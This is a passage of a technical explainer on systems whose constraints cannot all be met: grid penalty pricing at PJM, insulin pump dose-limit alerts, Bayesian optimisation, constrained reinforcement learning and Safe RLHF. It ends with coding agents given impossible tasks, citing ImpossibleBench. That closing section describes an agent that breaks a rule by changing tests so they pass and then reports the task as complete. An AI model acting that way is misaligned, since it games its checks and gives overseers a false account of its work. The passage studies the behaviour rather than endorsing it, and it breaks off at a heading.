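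Citadel also cited PJM's earlier description of the effect on prices as negligible. That description came from an analysis of 2017, which estimated that penalty pricing would have added $13.5 million to that year's payments across the whole market. In the analysis, the factor set the value for 8 per cent of the constraints that arose. On the Northern Neck, it set the price in 8 per cent of all intervals, including those with no congestion, which the court pointed out was a far higher frequency.

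The penalty price may have worked after all, by prompting Dominion to bring its upgrade forward. Dominion made its proposal after about five weeks of high prices, which is consistent with this, but PJM said that the upgrade was routine and already planned. The majority did not decide whether the price had had this effect, because Citadel had not properly raised the question with FERC first.

Judge Walker, who dissented, thought FERC had changed its test without saying so. In February, FERC had asked whether the price would encourage investment that helped relieve the congestion. In May, when there was evidence of such an investment, it objected that the upgrade might not fully resolve the congestion. Walker took no position on whether the upgrade justified restoring the price, but he would have sent the case back for FERC to explain itself.

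The ruling is weaker support for the suspension than the result suggests. The court asked whether FERC's decision was reasonable on the evidence, a test that gives the regulator wide discretion in setting prices. It did not find that a penalty price is useless during a temporary outage.

PJM could have avoided much of the dispute by separating the report of the overload from the charge for it. It could have published the size and duration of each overload on the Northern Neck while charging customers only what the turbines cost. FERC took a step in this direction by requiring regular filings on congestion there until the rebuild was complete. The filings were slow and written for a regulator rather than for someone who might reduce demand the next morning, but they recorded the problem while the price was suspended.

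The rebuild took almost two years longer than planned. PJM's *Fifteenth and Final Informational Filing on Status of Transmission Constraint* (2025) states that the two sections of the Lanexa line were finished in July 2023 and April 2024, and the last component of the project on 24 October 2025. PJM had seen no further congestion on the peninsula since its previous filing in July 2025, which it attributed partly to the completed work.

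### The rules and prices in 2026

PJM's *Transmission Constraint Penalty Factors*, the relevant section of its tariff in the version that took effect in June 2023, sets these default values.

| Where the factor applies | Default per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Real-time market, lines within PJM | $2,000 |
| Real-time market, lines managed jointly with a neighbour | $1,000, or another value the two operators agree on |
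| Day-ahead market, choosing which generators run | $30,000 |
| Day-ahead market, calculating prices | $2,000 |

The day-ahead market, which schedules the following day, has a penalty factor of $30,000. This is meant to ensure that the software always finds a schedule, and is high enough that the software uses almost every other option before planning an overload. Under the tariff, PJM and a neighbouring grid operator can still agree to relax a limit they share, and penalty pricing stops if PJM suspends the real-time market for more than 24 hours.

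In its 2022 filing, PJM raised the possibility of a general "circuit breaker" for penalty prices that last too long. It would work like a persistence rule in reverse, stopping the signal after a while instead of starting it. The 2023 version of the tariff section contains no such rule, only the exception for the Northern Neck, which was to last until the rebuild was complete.

PJM has since lowered one of the defaults, the factor for choosing day-ahead generators, from $30,000 to $2,000 on a long list of lines, because those lines made it difficult to reach a valid schedule (PJM, 2026). The software can now plan an overload on them when avoiding it would cost more than $2,000, where the threshold was previously $30,000. PJM issued the notice on 27 January 2026, one day before the change took effect, and the change applies until further notice. The market monitor had such short warnings in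 mind when it asked for a deadline.

The real-time penalty factor on these lines stayed at $2,000, and PJM still uses it to set prices. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitoring Report* (2026), a presentation from August, explains that operators may allow a line to exceed its limit when no generator can relieve it. The penalty factor then sets the marginal value, which the report calls a form of shortage pricing.

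These prices now noticeably affect the whole market, so PJM's description of the effect as negligible no longer holds. The average real-time price rose from $52.20 per megawatt-hour in the first quarter of 2025 to $87.57 in the first quarter of 2026. Penalty factors accounted for $9.73 of the increase, or more than a quarter, according to the market monitor's press release *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive*. The increase makes it more important to know whether anyone is responding to the price, which the breakdown by cost component doesn't show.

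Anyone can look up which lines are causing congestion, since PJM's *Market Operations Report* (2026) links to a public data feed of constraints and their marginal values. A value of $2,000 means the software could not hold the line within its limit at that cost. A single penalty factor gives the same value whether the overload was 1 MW or 50 MW. During the consultation on Order 844, Potomac Economics recommended that operators replace the single factor with a curve that rises with the size of the overload, and gave MISO and the New York operator as examples.

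Even a curve would measure the overload against the software's limit, which may differ from the line's physical rating. Operators can set that limit at a percentage of the rating, and XO Energy warned FERC that changing the percentage can also mask violations. For example, if the rating is 100 MW and the limit is set at 95%, a flow of 97 MW counts as an overload and costs $2,000. If an operator raises the percentage to 100%, the same flow is within the limit and the penalty price no longer applies.

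## Insulin pumps that alert after long delivery at the dose limit

PJM's software reports an overload to traders through a price, but an automated insulin pump has to report its shortfalls to the person wearing it, who may be asleep. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too large a dose can cause hypoglycaemia, dangerously low glucose that may lead to seizures or death. Too small a dose leaves glucose high and can lead to ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids called ketones.

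A sensor under the skin estimates glucose every few minutes, an algorithm sets the insulin dose, and the pump delivers it through a cannula, a thin tube in the skin. The pump gives a steady background supply, called basal insulin, and larger single doses, called boluses. With most pumps, the user must still request a bolus for each meal. A cap on automatic delivery guards against overdose. According to a July 2026 comparison of five pumps by ADCES, the US association of diabetes educators, the Omnipod 5's cap is at most four times a baseline rate that the pump calculates from the user's recent insulin use.

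### A feedback rule at its limit

Some pumps plan ahead with model predictive control, as refineries do. The review *Benefits and Challenges of Current Closed-Loop Technologies in Children and Young People* lists CamAPS FX as one of these. Medtronic's 670G and 780G instead use a feedback rule, which calculates the dose from glucose's current distance from the target, the accumulated distance over time and the speed at which glucose is changing, and allows for insulin already given. Because the rule doesn't search for a valid plan, it can't detect when none exists. If the calculated dose exceeds the cap, the pump delivers the cap.

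The target and the cap can still conflict. Suppose a user needs 1 unit of insulin an hour to keep glucose steady, and every extra unit lowers it by 40 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The sensor reads 280, and the goal is to reach 180, the top of the usual target range, within two hours. That takes 2.5 extra units, or a rate of 2.25 units an hour. If the cap is 2, glucose falls only to 200 and the margin on the target is −20. (Real insulin acts more slowly than this.)

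The 0.25 units an hour that the pump holds back resembles the slack in a controller with softened constraints. This shortfall doesn't mean that the target is out of reach, because glucose may come down an hour later with delivery still at the cap. Pumps therefore use a persistence rule and alert only after delivery has stayed at the cap for a long time.

### Why the cap may not be the problem

In the example, glucose should have fallen to 200 after two hours at the cap. The table gives three reasons the sensor might still read 280 and, for each, the real glucose level after those two hours with the existing cap and with a higher one.

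| Cause | Real glucose with a cap of 2 | Real glucose with a cap of 2.5 | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness has doubled the insulin needed to keep glucose steady | 280 | 240 | More insulin |
| Half the insulin leaks out at the skin | 280 | 260 | A new infusion set (the tubing and cannula) |
| The sensor is stuck at 280, and real glucose started at 160 | 80 | 40 | A new sensor |

Raising the cap helps in the first case, hides the leak in the second and causes dangerous hypoglycaemia in the third. Even with the existing cap, glucose in the third case would fall to 40 an hour later, so the pump shouldn't deliver at its maximum indefinitely without a check on the sensor.

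*A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* lists kinked, blocked, leaking and dislodged infusion sets as causes of under-delivery. Users commonly change the set every three days, but it can fail sooner, according to *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas*. The algorithm cannot detect such a failure directly. *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy* explains that these algorithms assume steady delivery and absorption, and count insulin as delivered even if the pump is not attached to the body.

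Pumps also have an alarm for blockages, but it can be slow. Tandem Diabetes lists a typical delay for its Mobi pump of 40 minutes at 2 units an hour and more than 17 hours at 0.1 units an hour. The delay is longer at low rates because the alarm depends on how much insulin has failed to get through. A leaking or dislodged cannula may never create enough back pressure to trigger it. Long delivery at the dose limit with no fall in glucose is therefore useful evidence of a fault that the pump cannot otherwise detect.

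When this happens, Omnipod's technical guide (2025) tells users to first test their blood with a separate meter, which would expose a stuck sensor. They then inspect the pump's attachment to the skin, check for ketones, and consider whether they need a correction bolus. This order is sensible because a bolus before the meter reading would be dangerous if the sensor were stuck, and a bolus through a dislodged cannula would do nothing.

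### What the pumps do after hours at the cap

The MiniMed 670G was the first commercially approved pump of this kind. If it spent too long at maximum or minimum delivery, it switched to a fixed rate called Safe Basal. If the user didn't resolve the problem within 90 minutes, the pump returned to manual mode, in which it delivered insulin at preset rates that didn't depend on sensor readings. A high-glucose alarm also ended automatic mode, according to Medtronic's *Exiting Auto Mode*.

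*Fast Acting Insulin Aspart Compared with Insulin Aspart in the Medtronic 670G*, a trial of two insulins, reports that the pump could stay at its maximum limit for 4 hours and at its minimum for 2.5 hours. Medtronic's page does not give these times. The trial also defines the high-glucose exit as more than 300 mg/dL for one hour or more than 250 mg/dL for three hours.

The next model, the 770G, kept the 90-minute limit and the high-glucose exit, as Medtronic's *Exiting SmartGuard Auto Mode* shows. The 780G changed both. Medtronic's *MiniMed 780G system user guide* gives the limit as 7 hours of maximum delivery, or 3 to 6 hours of minimum delivery depending on the reason. The pump then prompts for a meter reading and delivers a fixed rate for up to 4 hours before switching to manual mode. High glucose is no longer listed as a reason for leaving automatic mode. If the trial's figure for the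 670G is right, the time from reaching maximum delivery to losing automation doubled from 5.5 hours to 11.

| Pump | Too long at maximum delivery | Too long at minimum delivery or paused |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 670G | Fixed rate for 90 minutes, then manual mode | The same |
| MiniMed 780G | Alert after 7 hours, fixed rate for up to 4 hours, then manual mode | The same, but the alert comes after 3 to 6 hours |
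| Omnipod 5, older Pods | Alarm, and the user must switch to manual mode for at least 5 minutes | The same |
| Omnipod 5, newer Pods | Alarm, but automation continues | Alarm, and a fixed rate until the user acknowledges it |

A Pod is the disposable pump that an Omnipod user sticks to the skin. Omnipod says these alarms mean that delivery stayed at a limit "for too long", but doesn't give a number of hours. One passage in the guide suggests that the newer Pods also switch to a fixed rate after a long time at the maximum. However, the instructions for that alarm don't mention this, and ADCES says that the pump stays in automated mode.

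Both the 780G and the newer Omnipod depend on a prompt meter reading to resolve the uncertainty, but they handle delivery in opposite ways if the user sleeps through the alarm. Medtronic chose the 780G's fixed rate to minimise the risk of hypoglycaemia, so the pump may cut delivery while glucose is still high. This protects the user with the stuck sensor. For the user who is ill, a cut from 2 units an hour to 1 would make glucose rise by another 40 mg/dL every hour until somebody entered a meter reading. The Omnipod continues at the maximum, which helps the ill user but endangers the one with the stuck sensor.

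The other pumps in the comparison handle the cap differently. Tandem's pumps add an automatic correction bolus when basal delivery is at its maximum and the algorithm predicts high glucose. Cambridge University Hospitals says this dose is 60 per cent of a full correction, and Tandem limits it to 6 units. ADCES lists only a loss of sensor data as a reason for Tandem's pumps and the twiist to return to manual mode automatically.

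The iLet has no manual mode. If it loses its sensor, it can work from meter readings for up to 72 hours, according to ADCES, and then stops delivering insulin until a sensor is reconnected. It is the only design here that ends with no plan for delivering insulin, so its users need another way to take it.

### The rate a pump falls back to

Manual mode's value as a backup action depends on the rates programmed into it. A user who has spent months in automatic mode may not have updated them. *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies* (2025) warns that returning to badly set rates may cause persistently high or low glucose. It also states that all existing automated systems fall back on preset rates, which is not true of the iLet.

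While automation is still running, the 780G warns the user if the preset backup rates would deliver significantly more insulin than the user typically needs. That warning doesn't cover rates that are too low, which matter more if the pump has just spent seven hours at its maximum.

When an Omnipod 5 loses its sensor signal, it delivers the lower of its own baseline rate and the user's preset rate. If the algorithm had already paused insulin, the pause continues until the pump has been without sensor data for an hour. *Unsupervised home use of an overnight closed-loop system over 3–4 weeks* (2015) shows why the pause matters. It describes two adults in an early trial programme who had severe hypoglycaemia after a wireless fault interrupted automation. In both cases, the algorithm had suspended insulin before the connection failed, and the emergency came an hour after the interruption. Exercise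 probably also contributed to one case and an accidental overdose during an infusion-set change to the other.

### How often the 670G left automatic mode

In a three-month study of 105 children aged 7 to 13, the MiniMed 670G left automatic mode 5.8 times per child per week. *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children* compares the time these children spent in automatic mode with results from an earlier study of adolescents and adults.

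| Group | Participants | Median share of time in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 7 to 13 | 105 | 80.6% |
| Adolescents | 30 | 75.8% |
| Adults | 94 | 88.0% |

For the children, the remaining 19.4 per cent comes to about 33 hours a week, or at most about 5.6 hours per exit. The real average is probably lower, because some of that time would have had other causes. The study suggests that children did better than adolescents because their parents were closely involved. If so, the pump's performance depended partly on a second person answering its alerts.

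The exits did not lead to serious acute harm in this study. No child had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis while using the system, and episodes of severe high glucose fell from 0.89 to 0.71 per 100 days. Families in a supervised study may respond more reliably than they would at home.

The trial of two insulins recorded the reason for each exit. These are the combined counts.

| Reason for leaving automatic mode | Exits | Share |
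|---|---|---|
| High glucose | 359 | 30% |
| Unidentified | 317 | 27% |
| Too long at maximum delivery | 194 | 16% |
| User turned automatic mode off | 171 | 14% |
| Too long at minimum delivery | 144 | 12% |
| User suspended the pump | 9 | 1% |

High glucose and long spells at the dose limit caused 553 exits, but the trial recorded only 29 blockages. Even if some leaks went unnoticed, failed infusion sets probably didn't cause most of these exits. Missed meal boluses more likely explain many of them. *Evaluation of real-life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* found that the 670G raised time in the target range from 59.8 to 65.6 per cent over six months but did not reduce time above 250 mg/dL. It attributes the lack of reduction mostly to missed boluses. A missed bolus creates a temporary conflict between the glucose target and the dose limit, which replacing the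 infusion set doesn't resolve.

High-glucose exits also differed by type of insulin, with 217 on the standard insulin and 142 on the faster one, although exits after maximum delivery were slightly more common with the faster one (104 against 90). The counts alone don't show whether these differences were due to chance, but they fit the idea that faster insulin makes some targets achievable without changing the cap.

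None of these figures shows how many people stopped using the 670G altogether, or why. The 171 exits that users chose include hour-long breaks from automation as well as any exits by people who had lost patience with it.

### Whether more alerts make a pump safer

The argument for frequent alerts is that a false one takes a few minutes to deal with, while a missed one can put somebody in hospital. But each 670G exit also stopped automatic dosing, often while glucose was high, and the user had to act to restart it.

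Later results count against the claim that more reporting is always safer. The FLAIR trial tested the 670G and the algorithm now in the 780G in adolescents and young adults. *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that the newer system produced fewer alerts and more time in the target range, with similar time in hypoglycaemia. However, the newer algorithm also gives automatic correction boluses and has an adjustable target, so the trial can't show that fewer alerts caused the improvement. Better control would itself reduce alerts. Time in range is also a poor measure of rare emergencies, such as ketoacidosis after an infusion set fails, in which a late alert would do the most harm.

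Evidence on whether people stay with later pumps is also limited. Omnipod reports that 98 per cent of the 240 participants completed its three-month study, but finishing a supervised study does not show that people would choose to use the pump for years.

A later alert could cause harm. Suppose a cannula slips out at 22:00, when glucose is 160 mg/dL, and glucose then rises by 40 mg/dL an hour. The pump reaches maximum delivery at 22:30.

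| Time | Glucose (mg/dL) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 02:30 | 340 | A 670G leaves automatic mode after an hour above 300 |
| 03:15 | 370 | A 780G sounds its alarm for three hours at 250 or more |
| 03:30 | 380 | Two hours above 300, when ADCES advises a ketone check and a new infusion set |
| 05:30 | 460 | A 780G gives its alert for seven hours at maximum delivery |

In this case, the 670G alerts the user 45 minutes earlier than the 780G. The alert is valuable, but the exit that comes with it doesn't help, because no insulin reaches the body in either mode. The 780G's maximum-delivery alert would come far too late on its own, but its high-glucose alarm covers this case. Medtronic's *MiniMed 780G system frequently asked questions* confirms that this alarm sounds even if the user has silenced other alerts. Users can also set earlier alerts.

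The maximum-delivery alert is more useful for smaller, persistent problems. If glucose stays at 200 for seven hours with delivery at the cap, the high-glucose alarm never sounds, even though glucose is above target the whole time. The alarm depends on how far glucose is above target, and the alert depends on how long the pump has been delivering at its limit, so removing either would leave some faults unreported.

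A pump can report that it has reached its dose limit without interrupting anyone. The Omnipod 5 marks periods at maximum delivery with an orange bar on its glucose graph, so the user or a doctor can see a pattern even if no single period lasted long enough to trigger an alarm. If the bar appears after dinner every day, the meal doses may need adjusting. If it first appears on the third day of using an infusion site, the site is a more likely cause.

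## Learning systems whose safety limit cannot be met

Some systems can learn only by trial whether a setting respects a limit, unlike an insulin pump, whose dose cap is written into its software. An engineer tuning a chemical reactor may have no formula for how much unwanted byproduct each temperature produces, and has to run the reactor and measure it. If twenty settings have all broken the limit, there may be no safe setting, or the search may be unfinished. Trials can settle the question only at a stated level of confidence, without the exact certificate a linear solver can provide.

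### Declaring infeasibility from optimistic estimates

Bayesian optimisation is a search method for problems in which each trial is expensive. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far. The model predicts the outcome at every candidate setting and gives each prediction a standard deviation, which is small near settings already tried and large far from them. For a constraint margin, this gives an optimistic estimate, called the upper confidence bound, and a pessimistic one:

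optimistic estimate = mean + *k* × standard deviation

pessimistic estimate = mean − *k* × standard deviation

*No-Regret Constrained Bayesian Optimization of Noisy and Expensive Hybrid Models* (Lu and Paulson, 2023) presents constrained upper quantile bound (CUQB), an algorithm that uses the optimistic estimate both to search and to detect infeasibility. If the optimistic estimate of any constraint's margin is negative at every candidate, CUQB declares the problem infeasible and stops. Otherwise it tries the candidate with the best optimistic estimate of the objective among those whose optimistic margins are all non-negative.

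Suppose the reactor can run at a low, medium or high temperature. The margin is the byproduct limit minus the actual byproduct, in grams per litre. The engineer has tried the low and medium temperatures several times but has never tried the high one.

| Temperature | Mean margin | Half-width of the interval | Pessimistic estimate | Optimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −4 | 1 | −5 | −3 |
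| Medium | −2 | 1.5 | −3.5 | −0.5 |
| High | −3 | 4 | −7 | +1 |

All three means are negative, but the high temperature could still have a margin of up to +1, so CUQB tries it next instead of declaring the problem infeasible. If the result changes the mean there to −2.5 and the half-width to 1, the optimistic estimate falls to −1.5. All three optimistic estimates are then negative, and CUQB declares the problem infeasible. If the mean rises to +2 instead, with the same half-width, the pessimistic estimate is +1 and the engineer has found a safe setting, at the chosen level of confidence.

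### What the CUQB theorem guarantees

Lu and Paulson prove that if every candidate violates the same constraint, CUQB will declare infeasibility within a finite number of trials with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ. In the proof, −ε is the best margin that any candidate achieves on that constraint.

1. As long as CUQB has not declared infeasibility, every setting it tries has an optimistic estimate of at least zero.
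2. The true margin at that setting is −ε or lower, so the interval there must be at least ε wide.
3. After *T* trials, these widths add up to at least *T* × ε.
4. Trials also narrow the intervals, so the sum of the widths can grow only a little faster than the square root of *T*. For a large enough *T*, it can't reach *T* × ε, so CUQB must have made its declaration by then.

In symbols, the declaration comes no later than the first *T* for which

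√(log *T* × γ / *T*) < *C* × ε

Here γ measures how much *T* trials can reveal about the unknown function, and *C* is a positive constant. Halving the violation ε slightly more than quadruples the bound on the number of trials, so a reactor that barely misses its limit is the hardest to declare infeasible. The theorem doesn't give a value for *C*, so an engineer can't use it to set a deadline for the search.

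The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The unknown function is a random draw from the Gaussian process that the algorithm uses, and measurement errors follow a normal distribution.
- There are finitely many candidates.
- Any known formulas in the problem respond to changes in the unknown function at a limited rate.
- The information from trials grows slowly enough that log *T* × γ / *T* tends to zero.
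- The algorithm finds the exact optimum of its optimistic search problem at every step.

A false declaration is possible only if the optimistic estimate is too low at every safe setting. Lu and Paulson limit this risk by widening the intervals, measured in standard deviations, as the number of checks grows, so that the chance of any interval ever missing the true value stays below δ. With one constraint, three candidates and δ = 5 per cent, their formula gives a half-width of about 2.8 standard deviations at the first check and 5.0 at the hundredth. In their experiments they used a fixed 95 per cent level because the formula tends to be too cautious. This may work well for searching, but the proof no longer guarantees a limit on the chance of a false declaration.

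The assumption about the Gaussian process is the most likely to fail in practice. Suppose its settings overstate how similar the high temperature is to the medium one. The high temperature's half-width might then be 1 instead of 4, and its optimistic estimate −2, so CUQB would declare infeasibility before anyone had tried that temperature. An inexact search can cause the same error if it misses a peak in the optimistic estimate, as the local solver missed the better pump setting. Lu and Paulson acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover the practical version of the algorithm, which starts its local searches from only three points.

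### The earlier algorithm and its test

None of the problems in Lu and Paulson's experiments was infeasible, so the experimental evidence for the rule comes from CONFIG, the algorithm on which the rule is based. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) presented CONFIG in *Constrained Efficient Global Optimization of Expensive Black-box Functions* and compared it with four groups of earlier Bayesian methods, none of which could declare infeasibility. Some of those methods need a safe setting to start from, so they can't help an engineer who doesn't know whether one exists. Outside Bayesian optimisation, *Constrained, Global Optimization of Functions with Lipschitz Continuous Gradients* (2020) describes a search that relies on a limit on how fast each function's slope can change and can end with a proof of infeasibility.

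Xu and colleagues tested CONFIG on 50 random constraint functions, each shifted so that even the best setting broke the limit by 0.1. This violation was fairly small, since the functions had a standard deviation of about 1.4. CONFIG declared all 50 problems infeasible, after 16.3 trials on average. The result is encouraging, but the test favoured CONFIG because the random functions came from a Gaussian process, as CONFIG assumes. Xu and colleagues also tested only one size of violation, and they name badly chosen model settings as a limitation.

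CUQB's main addition is that it can use known formulas. In Lu and Paulson's reactor test, it learns the proportions of four substances and calculates the profit and the margins from them. CONFIG would have to learn the profit and each margin separately. A known formula could also let CUQB declare infeasibility before the first trial. For example, if a margin equals −1 − *h*², where only *h* is unknown, it can't exceed −1.

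### Conflicts between constraints, and searches that run out of trials

Both algorithms test the constraints one at a time, so their theorems don't cover every kind of infeasibility. Suppose the pipe from the earlier example allows flows from 0 to 10 litres per second. A flow of 10 gives a cooling margin of +5, and a flow of 0 gives a pipe margin of +4. Each constraint can be met at some flow, so accurate estimates would never trigger the test. The search for a flow where both optimistic margins are non-negative would eventually find none, but CUQB's published steps don't cover this case. Xu and colleagues write that CONFIG may declare infeasibility when this search has no solution, although their theorem covers only cases where a single constraint fails everywhere.

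*Constrained Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization through Optimistic Constraints Estimation* (2024) has a theorem for the general case, in which every candidate breaks at least one constraint. The theorem measures the violation by the best achievable margin. For the pipe, that margin is −0.5, so ε is 0.5.

If a search runs out of budget before it reaches an answer, CUQB returns the tried setting with the best pessimistic score after a heavy penalty for negative margins. It does this even if the problem is infeasible, so a program that reads only the setting could treat it as safe. The intervals contain enough information for a better report.

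| What the intervals show | What the program can report |
|---|---|
| At some setting, every pessimistic margin is zero or more | A safe setting exists, at the stated confidence |
| At every setting, at least one optimistic margin is negative | No safe setting exists, at the stated confidence |
| Neither | Unresolved |

If the best setting lies exactly on the limit, the search may never reach a conclusion. In *Safely Optimal*, Das, Azize and Basu study a related problem with a finite number of options and unknown linear constraints. They show that identifying the exact safe optimum is statistically unstable, and instead look for a safe option close to the best.

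### A multiplier that keeps rising

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy, a rule that chooses an action in every situation, by trying actions and collecting rewards. The constrained version also counts a cost, such as the number of times a robot falls, and limits its expected total. A common method adds a Lagrange multiplier λ, a penalty weight that changes during training. The program alternates between two steps:

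1. Improve the policy's score, which is its reward minus λ × (cost − limit).
2. Replace λ with max(0, λ + step size × (cost − limit)).

The multiplier rises while the policy's cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. Suppose the limit on expected cost is 25, the lowest cost any policy can reach is 30, and the step size is 0.1. If the program measures cost accurately, each update adds at least 0.1 × (30 − 25) = 0.5 to the multiplier, so after 1,000 updates it has risen by at least 500. One unit of cost now counts at least as much as 500 units of reward, so training focuses almost entirely on reducing cost. The resulting policy may be close to a least-violation answer, but its cost is still at least 30. The update rule has no step that reports infeasibility, so training still ends with a policy.

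A rising multiplier suggests that the limit can't be met but doesn't prove it. Suppose a policy with a cost of 20 exists, but training is stuck on one with a cost of 30. The multiplier again rises by 0.5 per update, and the log looks the same as in the infeasible case.

An engineer who knows the range of possible rewards can learn more from a rising multiplier. Suppose the total reward is always between 0 and 100, and the multiplier λ has reached 500. A policy that stays more than 0.2 below the cost limit scores more than 500 × 0.2 = 100, while any policy that breaks the limit scores less than 100. If a policy with that margin exists, the best policy for this multiplier would respect the limit, and the multiplier would fall. If the multiplier is still rising, either no policy stays more than 0.2 below the limit, or training has failed to find the best policy for the current multiplier.

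A trained policy can exceed its safety limit by a wide margin. *SafeExplorer* (2026) tests two constrained methods from the OmniSafe library on three simulated robots, with a cost of 1 for each fall. Both methods met the limit with Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner that can easily stay safe. Both exceeded it with the four-legged robots Ant and Go1, where the final cost was up to 19 times the limit. The tests don't show whether a policy within the limit exists for either of these two robots.

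### Infeasible states and infeasible policies

*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2024) separates two meanings of "infeasible". A state is infeasible if no policy can satisfy the constraints from there. A policy is infeasible in a state if it doesn't satisfy them from there, although another policy might. In the cost example, the state is infeasible if the lowest attainable cost is 30, but only the policy is infeasible if training gets stuck at 30 when 20 is possible. The comparison is loose because the paper considers constraints that must hold at every moment rather than limits on an expected total.

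A simulated car that has to brake in an emergency illustrates the difference. After 50 training steps, the policy drives the car into a state where it can no longer satisfy the constraint used in training. The car is still within the real safety limit at that point but breaks it later. After 10,000 steps, the policy keeps the car within the training constraint throughout. The early failure was therefore due to the policy, and giving up on the constraint would have been a mistake.

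Yang and colleagues also find that badly designed constraints can cause infeasibility. In their braking example, a predictive controller that plans too few steps ahead ends up without a valid plan, like the refinery tank's controller. Planning further ahead solves the problem. An engineer who sees a negative margin in training therefore needs to check both the policy and the constraint before concluding that the task is impossible.

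*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) calls a state infeasible if the current policy will lead from it to a violation, whereas Yang and colleagues would call the policy infeasible in that state. A report of an "infeasible state" could therefore mean either that the robot needs more training or that no training will help.

One way to test whether the limit can be met is to train a second policy solely to minimise the cost, much as a predictive controller can solve a separate problem that minimises only the slack. If this policy reaches a cost of 24, the limit of 25 is achievable, apart from measurement error. If its cost levels off at 30, the case for infeasibility is stronger because the policy wasn't also trying to earn reward, but training may still have missed a better policy. Proving infeasibility requires a lower bound above 25 that holds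 for every policy. A linear program can provide one for a small problem with known probabilities, but such a bound usually can't be obtained for a robot controlled by a large neural network.

### When cautious estimates rule out every policy

Some algorithms deploy a policy only if it is safe under a pessimistic estimate. At the start, the estimates can be so uncertain that no policy passes, even if many are safe. In the reactor example, all three pessimistic estimates were negative before the engineer tried the high temperature, even though that temperature might have been safe.

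*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) presents an algorithm that samples the possible results of every action in every state, calculates a cautious bound on each policy's risk, and searches for the best policy within slightly tightened limits. If no policy qualifies, the algorithm returns "UNRESOLVED", which is correct because more samples might allow it to certify a policy. To declare infeasibility, it would have to show that every policy fails even under optimistic estimates.

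The algorithm in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) also uses a pessimistic safety test, but it deploys the last candidate if none passes before the search reaches its cap. It is designed to limit the total violation over many episodes, so an occasional uncertified policy may be acceptable in a simulation. On a physical robot, the operator would need to know that the policy had not passed the test, and deploying it without recording this would be a silent fallback.

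A learning system can avoid this problem by falling back on a policy already known to be safe. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) uses such a policy whenever no other policy meets the safety limit under its cautious estimates, and proves that this happens only a logarithmic number of times. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise assumes that some policies are safe from the start, and proves that, with high probability, its safety constraint then stays feasible throughout learning. Neither guarantee helps if the engineer doesn't know whether a safe policy exists.

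Learning is also slow when safe policies exist but meet the limit only by a small margin. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) proves a bound on the number of trials needed to find a nearly optimal policy that violates no constraint. The bound grows with 1/ζ², where ζ measures the size of the feasible region, so shrinking ζ to a tenth of its value makes the bound 100 times as large. If the engineer allows small violations, the bound no longer depends on ζ. A problem near the boundary of feasibility therefore takes many trials either to solve or to declare infeasible.

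### Language models trained with a limit on harm

Developers use similar methods to train language models. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one, Safe RLHF, in which one model learns from human judgements to score how helpful an answer is, and another learns to score how harmful it is. Training then maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on the expected harm score, with a penalty for moving too far from the original language model.

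A model can probably meet a limit on harm alone in most cases, because it could refuse nearly every request. A conflict is more likely if the developer also requires a minimum level of helpfulness. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the standard method for several constraints, which gives each one its own multiplier. If two requirements conflict, their multipliers may both keep rising. In the pipe example, with a step size of 0.1, the sum of the two multipliers would rise by at least 0.1 at every update, because the two margins always add up to −1. Multipliers that rise together can suggest which requirements to examine, but they don't prove that those requirements conflict.

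Meeting a limit on expected harm doesn't make every answer safe. If 99 answers have a harm score of −1 and one has a score of +50, the average is −0.49, which satisfies a limit of zero. HC-RLHF, a method from 2025, replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence probabilistic guarantee. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also objects that the multiplier method's guarantee holds only on average, and that developers can't average the parameters of large models. It instead uses a fixed penalty for any expected harm above the limit, but this penalty also applies to the average, not to each answer.

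With a fixed penalty, the developer has no multiplier to watch, and a cap on the multiplier can make the log misleading. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets such a cap when it fine-tunes Pythia-70m, a small language model. If the cap were 100 in the earlier example, where the multiplier rises by at least 0.5 per update, the multiplier would reach the cap within 200 updates and stay there. On a graph, this flat line could look like successful convergence. The developer can tell the difference by also plotting the measured cost, which would still be at least 30, above the limit of 25.

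## Coding agents given tasks that cannot be done within the rules

After training, most limits on a language model's work come as written instructions. A coding agent is a language model with tools to read files, edit them and run programs, so it can work through a programming task in many steps. Its instructions usually include a specification, which describes what the code should do, and tests the code must pass. They may also forbid the agent to change the tests. If a test contradicts the specification, no code can meet all these demands, so the feasible set is empty.

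*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives the example of a function that must count the numbers in a range that are divisible by 3 and have as many even digits as odd ones. Only 12 and 18 qualify between 10 and 20, but one test expects a count of 3. The specification, that test and the ban on changing tests form a conflict set.

An agent in this position can stop and report the contradiction. It can also write correct code, leave the one test failing and explain why, which is a least-violation answer with an honest report. An agent that breaks a rule to make the test pass and then reports the task as complete has used a silent fallback that looks like success.

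Conflicting constraints are harder for an agent to handle than for a solver. An agent's constraints are sentences, which leave room for interpretation. Programmers often write a test to settle a detail the specification leaves open, so an agent is sometimes right to follow the test over the specification. An agent may also be able to edit the files that contain its constraints, whereas a linear solver can't change the limits it receives. Finally, a solver returns a status such as "infeasible", but an agent returns only files and text, and the program that called it may check only whether the tests passed.

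### How ImpossibleBench builds its tasks

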